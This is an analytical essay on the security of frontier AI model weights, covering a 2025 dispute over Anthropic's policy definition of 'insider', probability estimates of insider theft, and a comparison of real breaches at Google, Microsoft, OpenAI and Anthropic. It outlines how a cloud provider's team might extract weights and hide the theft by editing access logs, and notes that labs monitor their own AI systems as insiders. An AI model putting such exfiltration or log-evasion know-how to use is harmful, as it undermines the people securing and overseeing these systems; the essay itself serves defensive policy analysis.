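A lab that rents its machines relies on another company's technicians, administrators and managers, who control the building and the software that the lab's own runs on. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in public with two Anthropic employees about whether such people could steal Claude's weights. Much of the exchange concerned the wording of an Anthropic policy, which determined how many people Anthropic had promised to guard against.

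### Habryka's argument

Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which Anthropic explains how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models. He started from the claim that a lab's weights are at most as safe as its compute providers, and reasoned in four steps:

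1. Anthropic had promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams", and had made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka inferred this from the number of cloud regions that offer Claude.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies wanted the weights, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine that held them. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect a newly started copy of Claude to a machine of its choice. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras or tamper-proof logs of its own at these sites.
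4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without great difficulty.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, and his concern was whether the policy meant anything. He did not think the arrangement was especially reckless, and he wasn't sure strong security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

For the fourth step, he relied on Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which describes protections that he said were not yet standard in data centres. The TEE.fail attack on server enclaves, published a month earlier, only partly supports him, because the researchers used it to extract keys, not a model's weights.

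Another participant in the discussion objected that physical access to a server doesn't by itself let someone read its data, and cited Amazon's Nitro system, which locks out Amazon's own operators. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Nitro also protects less against an order from Amazon's management than against a rogue administrator, because Amazon designed it.

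He suspected, without much confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's. If so, adding Microsoft as a host would also have made the weights easier for outside criminals to reach.

### Would a cloud company do it?

Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared the likely scandal to the one at Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests despite the enormous consequences.

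On X, Habryka described a situation in which the bet might pay. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 30% × 10%, or 3% of the company's value, so the theft pays on average only if getting caught would cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. His opponents replied that this would be a serious crime, that executives would go to prison, and that no company would treat it as a business calculation. Habryka agreed that it did not look like a good bet yet.

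The 6% is one person's guess, and it is hard to check even though the year has ended. If a provider stole the weights and edited its own access logs, the theft might never be discovered.

### What Anthropic meant by "insider"

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 14 May 2025, determined whether such a theft would have broken Anthropic's promise. Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels, and later that month it activated the relevant level, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. Under ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

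The policy's scope included politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without choosing a particular target. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new kinds of attack from unknown software flaws. Habryka considered whether the exclusion for non-state groups might cover Amazon and Google, but rejected the idea because a company that already runs the machines doesn't need a new kind of attack.

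A footnote to "internal employees" divided insiders into two groups by their access to systems that process model weights. "Basic insider risk" came from insiders with no permanent or temporary access. "Sophisticated insider risk" came from insiders who had permanent access or could request temporary access, whether or not they had any unusual skill. An Anthropic recruiter would normally belong to the first group, and an engineer who can request an hour on a machine that serves Claude would belong to the second. Anthropic promised strong controls against the first group only.

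Until 14 May, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a foreign government. It explained the change in a changelog, which is still in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic thought the main danger at ASL-3, that many people would get help with biological or chemical weapons, was more likely to come from a trick that let anyone get past a model's safeguards than from theft. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much.

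The exclusion can also weaken the promise to stop criminals. Criminal groups often get in by hijacking an employee's account, and the most useful accounts belong to people with access to the weights. A company that has not designed its defences to stop those people from misusing their access may struggle to stop a criminal who has taken over one of their accounts.

The footnote did not specify whose employees could be insiders. If a cloud technician or executive counted as an insider with access, that person was out of scope and Habryka's scenario broke no promise. If not, they belonged with the corporate espionage teams, which were in scope. The text favours the second reading, and so Habryka. The footnote relies on the words "internal employees", and the changelog justifies the exclusion by the small number of employees who could steal a model, which fits Anthropic's own staff better than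 the staff of three cloud companies.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections wherever it deployed Claude, including cloud sites, without exception. He could not discuss particular partnerships. But a lab can apply the same protections at every site without designing them to stop the site's owner. Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with its executives' backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May update, which had put sophisticated insiders out of scope, addressed the concern.

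Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, also considered the scenario out of scope. He did not think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

Karnofsky defended the broad meaning of "insider" with a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorised access pose a similar problem whoever employs them, and that a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, so he thought it was enough to keep out most opportunistic thieves. He acknowledged that his reading might be the unusual one.

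Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and all had taken "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had assumed 50 to 100. One participant posted a search of RAND's 2024 study. The search did not settle what the term means, although the study mentions only employees nearly everywhere it discusses insiders.

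Karnofsky disputed the count. He thought the outsiders covered by the definition would be fewer than the people inside Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote referred to access to systems that process weights, and that data-centre managers clearly had such access. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking colleagues, he did not know why the footnote referred to systems.

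If only people with authorised access to the weights are sophisticated insiders, then a provider's technicians and managers who can reach the machines but lack that authorisation are attackers whom Anthropic had promised to stop. Karnofsky accepted this and had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. Habryka thought the protection was probably inadequate and still estimated that hundreds of people, or possibly only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights.

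By the end they mostly disagreed about whether a provider's team could get the weights out of a working machine. Neither side gave enough evidence to settle this, because Anthropic would not describe its arrangements and Habryka was reasoning from what he knew about data centres in general. Habryka had the better case on the wording. Karnofsky's doubts that such a theft was likely in 2025 seem reasonable, since a cloud company would have risked its whole business for a model that competitors were likely to match within months.

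Karnofsky's reassurance applied only for a limited time, however, and Anthropic's own forecasts suggest that this period may be ending. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible in its safety roadmap that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. A model that speeds up its owner's research that much would be far more tempting to a rival than Claude was in November 2025.

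### What later versions of the policy changed

Habryka suggested three changes, in order of preference: an explicit exception for the major compute providers, a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at the very least a definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise this point, and that he now doubted that so much specific detail belonged in such a policy.

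The next version, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. As of version 3.4, in force from July 2026, Anthropic no longer lists the attackers it aims to stop and does not define an insider. It commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous capabilities, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

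The recommendations are much stricter about insiders than the 2025 policy was. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. It would apply controls to all employees, including the chief executive, and to contractors. It also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 against the strongest plausible attackers.

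The one exception is that developers subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Anthropic both belonged to such a regime, Anthropic could rent cloud capacity from Google without having to defend Claude against Google as a company. This is close to the exception Habryka wanted, but no such regime exists yet.

The rewrite removed the contradiction mainly by dropping the promise. Anthropic still hopes and expects to be highly protected against most attackers who want its weights, but says it cannot guarantee how effective its defences will be against future attackers. Outsiders can no longer judge whether Anthropic has kept its word by comparing a named group, such as corporate espionage teams, with the defences at a particular cloud site.

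### Why headcount is a poor guide

The gap between 75 people (the middle of Habryka's lower range) and 2,500 (the middle of the higher one) looks alarming. Suppose each person with access independently has a 0.01% chance per year of leaking the weights, an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks them in a year is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about 0.7% for 75 people and about 22% for 2,500.

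The sum's weakest assumption is that everyone is equally likely to steal the weights. A researcher with permission to copy a checkpoint might need one command. A technician who replaces fans has to learn which machine holds Claude, get past whatever protects its memory, and carry or send out a terabyte unnoticed. If the technicians were about 33 times less likely to succeed than the researchers, 2,500 of them would add the same 0.7% as 75 researchers.

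Vetting and approval rules can matter as much as the number of people with access. If better vetting cut each person's chance to a tenth, the 22% would fall to about 2.5%. It would also fall to about 2.5% if nobody could touch the weights without a second person's approval and the approvers stopped nine bad requests out of ten. Both measures together would cut it to about 0.25%, which is lower than the risk from 75 people with neither.

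Anthropic's *Frontier model security* describes two-person authorisation, under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must give a colleague a business reason and get permission for a limited time. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's more than 100 security controls in May 2025 included two-person authorisation for access to weights. Its policy page still lists plans from October 2024 for a physical security key for each request, research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and fake weight files that raise an alarm when opened (Anthropic, 2026).

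Approval works only if the approver pays attention. Someone who receives forty routine requests a day may stop reading them. In the calculation above, the risk would be about 12% if approvers caught only half of the bad requests. The research tools also help here, because they are designed to give fewer people a reason to ask.

The assumption that staff act independently also fails in the cases that matter most. An intelligence service may recruit several people, and a manager may give orders to a whole team. Two approvers who report to the same executive offer little protection if that executive wants to steal the weights.

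Habryka's scenario, in which a cloud company's leadership orders a theft, therefore does not belong in the sum. Its probability does not rise with the number of technicians, and background checks on them would do little to reduce it. One remedy is to give the second approval to someone at the lab, so that no one at the provider can open a machine holding Claude without an Anthropic employee's agreement. Confidential computing aims for the same result by keeping the key with the lab, but it works only to the extent that the hardware resists attack.

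### Which threats ownership removes

A firm that owns its data centres avoids the risk that a rival cloud provider will steal its model weights, but it still faces most other insider threats. Google, for example, does not face this risk with Gemini because it runs its own data centres.

| Threat | Lab that rents | Firm that owns and runs its sites |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's management orders a theft | Possible at each provider | Removed, except where the firm places copies with other companies |
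| A data-centre technician steals or sells access | Possible; the provider hires and supervises the technician | Possible; the firm hires and supervises the technician |
| A researcher copies the weights | Possible | Possible |
| A state recruits or plants someone | Possible in the lab and at each provider | Possible in the firm |
| Outside guards, builders or repair crews help a thief | Possible; the provider usually chooses them | Possible; the firm chooses them |

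The first row matters more for a lab that uses more cloud providers. Habryka's 6% covered three companies. If each were equally likely to make an attempt, independently of the others, a lab with a single provider would face a chance of about 2%. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* counts Anthropic's spread across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others as a strength, because it gives the company more room for error if data centres open late. But each additional provider is another company that Anthropic has to trust with its weights.

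The jobs in the second row would still exist, but under a different employer. Someone would still have to replace failed chips, and working for the same company as the researchers does not make a technician with debts or a grudge more honest. If a firm took over all 2,500 people in the earlier calculation and changed nothing else, the result would still be 22%.

In October 2026 Anthropic added data-centre physical security and the security of its computing platform to its goals, saying that both matter more as it builds out its own data centres and runs more "bare-metal" deployments. On bare metal, the customer gets the whole machine without the provider's usual software layer underneath. That gives the provider's administrators fewer ways in, but the customer has to secure more of the machine.

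A firm that owns a data center may still rely on outside workers, including the guards at the gate. Anthropic's job notice for a *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)* covers both sites Anthropic owns and sites it shares with an operator. The person hired will manage guard companies, equipment installers and building contractors. Anthropic wants someone who understands how controls, suppliers and incident response differ when it is the operator rather than the tenant.

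Owning the full stack protects least against theft by states. An intelligence service can place a recruit at whichever company is easiest to enter, or approach existing staff. Linwei Ding, who took AI secrets from Google, the company that comes closest to owning the full stack, was a Google engineer rather than a supplier's employee. A lab that rents computing from several companies gives a state more employers to choose from, but a large integrated firm may offer as many useful jobs.

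### Power over employees and over a supplier's staff

Owning the full stack gives a lab more control over technicians, mainly because it can choose and monitor them directly. It decides whom to hire, can run background checks within the law, sees who logs in and who enters which room, and can move someone off sensitive work the same day. A lab that uses a cloud provider can put many of these requirements into its contract, but the provider still carries them out. The lab normally can't dismiss the provider's technicians, and it may learn of a suspicious incident only if the provider chooses to report it or the contract requires it to.

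The clearest difference between the two groups is in how well a firm can monitor them. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for worrying behaviour by insiders. It can do this for its own systems because it controls the records, but when a cloud technician opens a rack, the event goes into the provider's records. In Habryka's scenario, the provider's management steals the weights and also controls the records that would show the theft.

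Relying on suppliers to vet people is a known weakness elsewhere in the AI industry. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. These people could talk to the models but not copy the weights, and the missing filters were Anthropic's mistake. But the episode shows how many people a lab can let into a sensitive system without vetting them itself.

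Direct control helps less if the firm uses it less well than a cloud provider would. According to Anthropic, big technology companies already widely use multi-person approval to defend against insiders and the most advanced attackers. A young lab that takes over its own sites may replace an experienced security operation with a new one. Anthropic describes its data-centre security group as "still in build mode" and wants a leader who can act without waiting for mature procedures. It also acknowledges in *Previous goals* (2026) that its early experiments with extreme security focused on how isolated computing would affect productivity, not on physical controls.

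Dividing the work between two companies also has an advantage, because a theft that needs both physical access and a login would take cooperation between people at different employers. A researcher at a specialised lab usually can't enter the provider's machine rooms, and the provider's technicians usually have no login for the lab's systems. An integrated firm can build the same separation between departments, but must enforce it on its own managers, who may find it inconvenient.

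A lab that leases an entire site could also narrow the gap in powers if the provider let it approve each technician by name. The provider is more likely to agree when it runs a dedicated site for one large tenant than when the same crew looks after thousands of customers. A well-prepared spy might still pass either company's vetting.

Anthropic counts its own AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour it wants to monitor, because they now do much of the work of developing new models. A model that can run code on the lab's systems might reach files that no cloud technician could, and moving the machines into a building the lab owns does not change the model's access.

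## What known breaches show about integrated firms and specialised labs

Real break-ins help test arguments that otherwise rest on invented probabilities and laboratory attacks. The best-known cases at integrated firms happened at Google and Microsoft between 2009 and 2025, and the cases at specialised labs happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. What each case shows about ownership depends on which layer failed, who controlled it, and how close the intruder came to model weights.

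### How Google rebuilt its logins after 2009

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers operating from China had broken into its corporate network the month before and stolen intellectual property. The hackers used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's web browser to take control of employees' computers, then moved on to more valuable systems. The New York Times reported that they copied code from the program that handled passwords for Google's services. The same campaign, later known as Operation Aurora, hit at least twenty other large companies. Google thought the hackers' main aim was to read the email of Chinese human-rights activists.

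A hijacked office computer was so useful because Google, like most companies at the time, trusted machines on its own network more than machines outside it. Google spent the following years removing that trust. Under the new system, BeyondCorp, employees can open internal programs from any network, but a gateway first checks each request to confirm who the employee is, whether Google manages the laptop and has kept it up to date, and whether that person may use that program on that laptop. An intruder who hijacks a laptop can therefore reach at most what its owner could.

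Google also changed how its services recognise people who have already logged in. A login system normally gives each user a token, a short piece of data signed with a secret key. Other services check the signature without contacting the login system again, so anyone who steals the key can forge a valid-looking token for any user. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts that investigated major breaches, said in 2024 that Google records each token in a database at issue where possible. A forged token therefore fails even if its signature is valid.

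Hackers broke into Google in 2009 through a flaw in another company's software, even though Google owned most of its stack. Ownership helped afterwards, because Google could change its network, login service and internal programs together without waiting for suppliers. The attack happened long before frontier model weights existed, but the systems Google rebuilt are among those that now protect Gemini.

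### The signing key that Microsoft lost

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of about 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's code, its corporate email service also accepted the tokens.

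Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had failed to retire it by 2023, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack*. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a replacement caused a large outage. The Board concluded that the old key and the flaw together would have let an attacker open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's hosted email service.

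The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft in June 2023, when it spotted unusual access in detailed logs that it paid extra for. When the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in April 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the Board calling the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

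The Board also found that other large cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google's researchers had linked part of the hacking group to the 2009 attack on Google, so related attackers had hit two integrated firms 14 years apart. By the time of the second attack, Google had rebuilt the kind of system that failed at Microsoft. Owning a layer of the stack lets a company fix it, but Microsoft had not fixed its system before the attack.

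The Board also criticised Microsoft for letting an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its corporate network in 2021 without detecting that hackers had already compromised the laptop. This supports the argument that integrated firms take on other companies' security problems as they grow.

However, the people whose email the hackers read were mostly Microsoft's customers. They relied on a login system they could not inspect or repair, much as a lab that rents its computing relies on its provider's. The security company Wiz argued that the stolen key could also have given access to other Microsoft services, a claim Microsoft dismissed as speculation. The case therefore counts equally against large integrated firms and against depending on one. The known victims had email stolen, and no one has reported that the hackers went after AI models.

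### An old test account and Microsoft's repairs

Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft in late November 2023 by guessing the password of an old test account that had no two-factor authentication. A program attached to the account still had wide permissions in Microsoft's main corporate systems, and the hackers used it to read the email of senior executives and of staff in the security and legal departments. Microsoft noticed them about seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024.

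Microsoft said in March 2024 that the hackers had used information from the stolen email to reach some of its internal systems and source code, and were trying to enter more systems. The information included passwords and other secrets that customers had shared with the company. In April the US government told federal agencies to search their correspondence with Microsoft and replace any passwords it contained.

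Microsoft announced its security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in early November 2023, shortly before the Russians got in. It expanded the programme in May 2024, after the Board's report, and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. By September 2024 Microsoft said it had moved its signing keys into dedicated hardware that replaces them automatically, and had deleted 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants (separately administered accounts, like the one the Russians had entered). In 2025 it reported that the service that signs consumer tokens ran on confidential virtual machines.

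These changes directly address both intrusions, but the figures come from Microsoft's own progress reports. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) gives a little outside support. Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board and had led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, wrote in April 2024 that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to remove outdated systems and improve its basic security, but most of the measures were not yet in place.

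An old, large company can collect many forgotten accounts, as Microsoft's 5.75 million inactive tenants show. But Microsoft could also delete those tenants and replace its signing system for every customer in one programme, which no customer could have done.

### Software from outside suppliers

All the companies here, including Google, use software that other companies write or run. In 2026 intruders got into both OpenAI and Anthropic through such software, although the flaws that let them go further were partly the labs' own.

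*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI employees' accounts on 25 July. They first used a software flaw to take control of OpenAI's public help forum, which an outside company, Discourse, hosts. A mistake in OpenAI's own sign-in system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of employees who had logged in to the forum.

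The accounts were valuable because employees had connected them to other services. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could work on the company's internal code on an employee's behalf. To prove they had this access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used an employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal code repository. They reached the internal code less than 72 hours after their first discovery.

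OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers' first report and later paid them $6,500. It said the payment was for the fault in its own systems, because its reward scheme did not permit tests of the hosted forum. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 had found the weakness in the forum's software after the researchers asked it to examine one component.

Discourse controlled the layer that failed first, but OpenAI controlled the sign-in system that turned a forum break-in into access to its code. Moving to its own data centres would not have changed either of these. The breach was caused by a combination of products, which the attack-surface argument predicts for integrated firms, but it happened at a specialised lab. OpenAI's staff use the same ChatGPT and Codex accounts that it sells to the public, so a flaw in the public service can also weaken its internal security.

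Access to code does not by itself give access to weights. The researchers stopped after proposing a change to a program, which would have had no effect until someone approved it and a system ran it. An attacker who continued might have found passwords in the code or learned which machines held the models, but it is unclear from Hacktron's account how much further they would have got.

Criminals reached some of the same company's code by another route in 2026. They planted malicious code in packages that programmers download from public libraries, an attack known as "Mini Shai-Hulud". The code compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The attackers got into a limited part of OpenAI's internal code and stole a small number of credentials. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that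 they reached production systems or its core intellectual property.

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, targeted Anthropic in October. Its AI agents got in within 12 hours through the kind of administrative, sales and personnel software that most companies buy, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral said the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

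Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and disputed much of the rest. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Washington Post, Anthropic said Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the purchased tools. If so, the 12 hours Cathedral claimed cover only the successful part of its attempt. The systems Cathedral entered held some business contacts and basic account records, but the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the weights.

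Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access that day. It disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed repairs, and it found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to the minimum, as good practice requires.

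Both companies had reasons to present the episode as they did. Cathedral sells AI security tools to governments and companies, and Anthropic was weeks from listing its shares. The most useful outside opinion came from Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read Cathedral's draft report at The Washington Post's request. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside applications that connect to company systems are a difficulty for everyone, and that Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better.

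A similar breach at Google suggests that full-stack ownership would not have prevented this one. In June 2025 criminals got into a Google database hosted by Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, and copied contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. Google sells its own office software but, like Anthropic, used an outside tool for sales. The full stack in AI does not usually include software for handling invoices or job applications.

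Anthropic's account gives some evidence in favour of a small firm with few products. If Cathedral's agents did fail for days against Anthropic's own software, that software was harder to break into than the systems Anthropic had bought. But only Anthropic has reported those failures, and a few days of attempts by one start-up is a mild test compared with what a state could do.

### Employees and contractors

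The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an insider is the case of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). During that period he was negotiating to become the technology chief of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own AI company.

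Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, and that some contained chip designs. Google had hoped these chips would give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. A lab that rents Google's chips does not hold the designs, so it cannot lose them. Owning the chip layer therefore gave Google more secrets to protect and more engineers with a legitimate reason to read them.

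The theft is weak evidence about the safety of weights, because weights are much larger than documents. At an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, two thousand pages of plain text, or about 6 megabytes, would take under a minute to transfer, while a two-terabyte model would take months.

Ding copied the files from Google's network to an account on Google's own cloud, so Google controlled both ends of the transfer. This did not stop the copying, but it helped Google reconstruct what he had done. According to the 2024 indictment, in December 2023 Google questioned Ding about a later upload, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his network activity history and found the earlier copies, some more than a year old.

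A jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for China's benefit. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

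Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned his company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus.

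The ruling makes the case a less useful example of state espionage but a more worrying sign about Google's defences. If a disorganised thief could copy files for about a year before anyone noticed, a trained agent in the same job might have gone undetected for longer. Thiergart had already cited the case in a 2025 talk to show how exposed even a company with a strong reputation for security can be.

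The insider case at OpenAI is much less clear. On 9 October 2026 authorities arrested an engineer who allegedly hid a recording device in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to model weights. Even if the accusation is true, a hidden microphone might pick up plans, research ideas or a password read aloud, but it could not copy a terabyte of model weights. The weak point would be the office and the people allowed into it, which every company must protect whether or not it owns a data centre.

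In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate models' answers, had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used the key to access models that their work did not cover, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which had restricted access. According to The Next Web, this access had been possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

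Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It said that nobody had taken weights, reached customers' data or entered its core networks. The key let the contractors query the model, which is enough to misuse or distil it but does not give them a copy of its weights.

Owning the machines would not have helped here either, because the weakness was in how Anthropic gave its raters access. Integrated firms also use outside raters. Google, for example, has used GlobalLogic contractors to assess Gemini's answers.

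AI companies are now spending more to counter this kind of threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff. The company said in its stock-market filing that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

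Meta, an integrated firm, has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such barriers let a large company treat most of its own staff as outsiders. Like the measures at OpenAI's offices, they protect conversations and research at least as much as weights.

### The cases side by side

| Incident | What failed | Who controlled it | What the intruder got | Weights |
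|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Web browser, then trust in the office network | Microsoft; Google | Intellectual property, reportedly including password-system code | No frontier models yet |
| Google, 2022–23 (Ding) | Limits on what staff could copy | Google | Chip and data-centre secrets | Not in the charges |
| Microsoft, 2023 (signing key) | Key management and token checks | Microsoft | Customers' email | None reported |
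| Microsoft, 2023–24 (Russian hackers) | Old test account | Microsoft | Executives' email, some source code | None reported |
| Google, 2025 (sales database) | Access to an outside sales tool | Google; Salesforce | Business contacts | None reported |
| Anthropic, April 2026 (contractors) | Access system for outside raters | Anthropic; its vendors | Use of a restricted model | Not taken, according to Anthropic |
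| OpenAI, 2026 (public code packages) | Packages from outside, then two staff devices | Outside programmers; OpenAI | Some internal code, a few credentials | No evidence of loss, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July 2026 (Hacktron) | Hosted forum, then sign-in system | Discourse; OpenAI | Employee accounts, a route to internal code | None reported; the researchers stopped early |
| Anthropic, October 2026 (Cathedral) | Purchased business software | Outside vendors; Anthropic | Personnel, sales and internal messages | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
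| OpenAI, October 2026 (alleged recording device) | Office security | OpenAI | Not established | No sign of access, according to OpenAI |

Nearly all these failures came from logins, permissions or people. None of them began with a chip, a server or a break-in at a data centre, and owning that infrastructure is usually what separates an integrated firm from a specialised lab. Both halves of the table include failures that were the companies' own fault. In the 2026 cases, intruders first got in through purchased software, but the lab's own settings or permissions determined what they could do next.

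### What ten cases can prove

According to reports from the companies, courts and investigators, none of these intruders got a frontier model's weights. But five cases of each kind are too few to show whether break-ins at specialised labs or at integrated firms are more likely to reach the weights. If each break-in at a lab had a hypothetical 30% chance of ending in a theft of weights, five in a row would still produce no theft about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

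Several of the ten breaches had aims other than stealing weights. The Chinese and Russian groups that entered Microsoft wanted email, and the people who took Google's business contacts wanted customer records. Hacktron and Cathedral were trying to expose weaknesses and say they held back from sensitive data. A spy with a year to work might have started in the same places and then moved towards the machines that held the models, as the Russian group moved from email to source code.

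The companies also differ in age, size and circumstances. The Google and Microsoft incidents are spread over 16 years, while all five lab incidents date from 2026. This does not mean that labs suffer break-ins more often, because they have only recently become famous targets and AI agents have made it much easier to search for flaws, as both Hacktron and Cathedral demonstrated. Google has also had since 2009 to learn from its worst break-in. A fairer comparison would look at how Google and Microsoft fared in 2026 under the same kind of search, but no one has published one.

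How much the public learns about a breach depends heavily on whether the company has to report it. Since December 2023, a US stock-market rule has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it important to investors. Microsoft announced the Russian intrusion in a filing of this kind. Private companies have no such duty. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of discussions about its technology. OpenAI told its staff, but its executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The public learned of the breach only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

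Anthropic has published more about its own failures than most companies, including the contractors' use of Mythos Preview. But according to The Next Web, a Claude instance that Anthropic asked to review its August 2026 risk report objected that the company had removed one incident entirely when it could have published an outline. Anthropic called the criticism fair. Disclosing more makes a company look worse in a table like the one above.

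Independent inquiries are even rarer. The Cyber Safety Review Board could question Microsoft's staff and compare the company's practices with its competitors', and most of what outsiders know about the stolen key comes from that work. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. The accounts of the lab incidents come from the labs, the people who broke in, and journalists.

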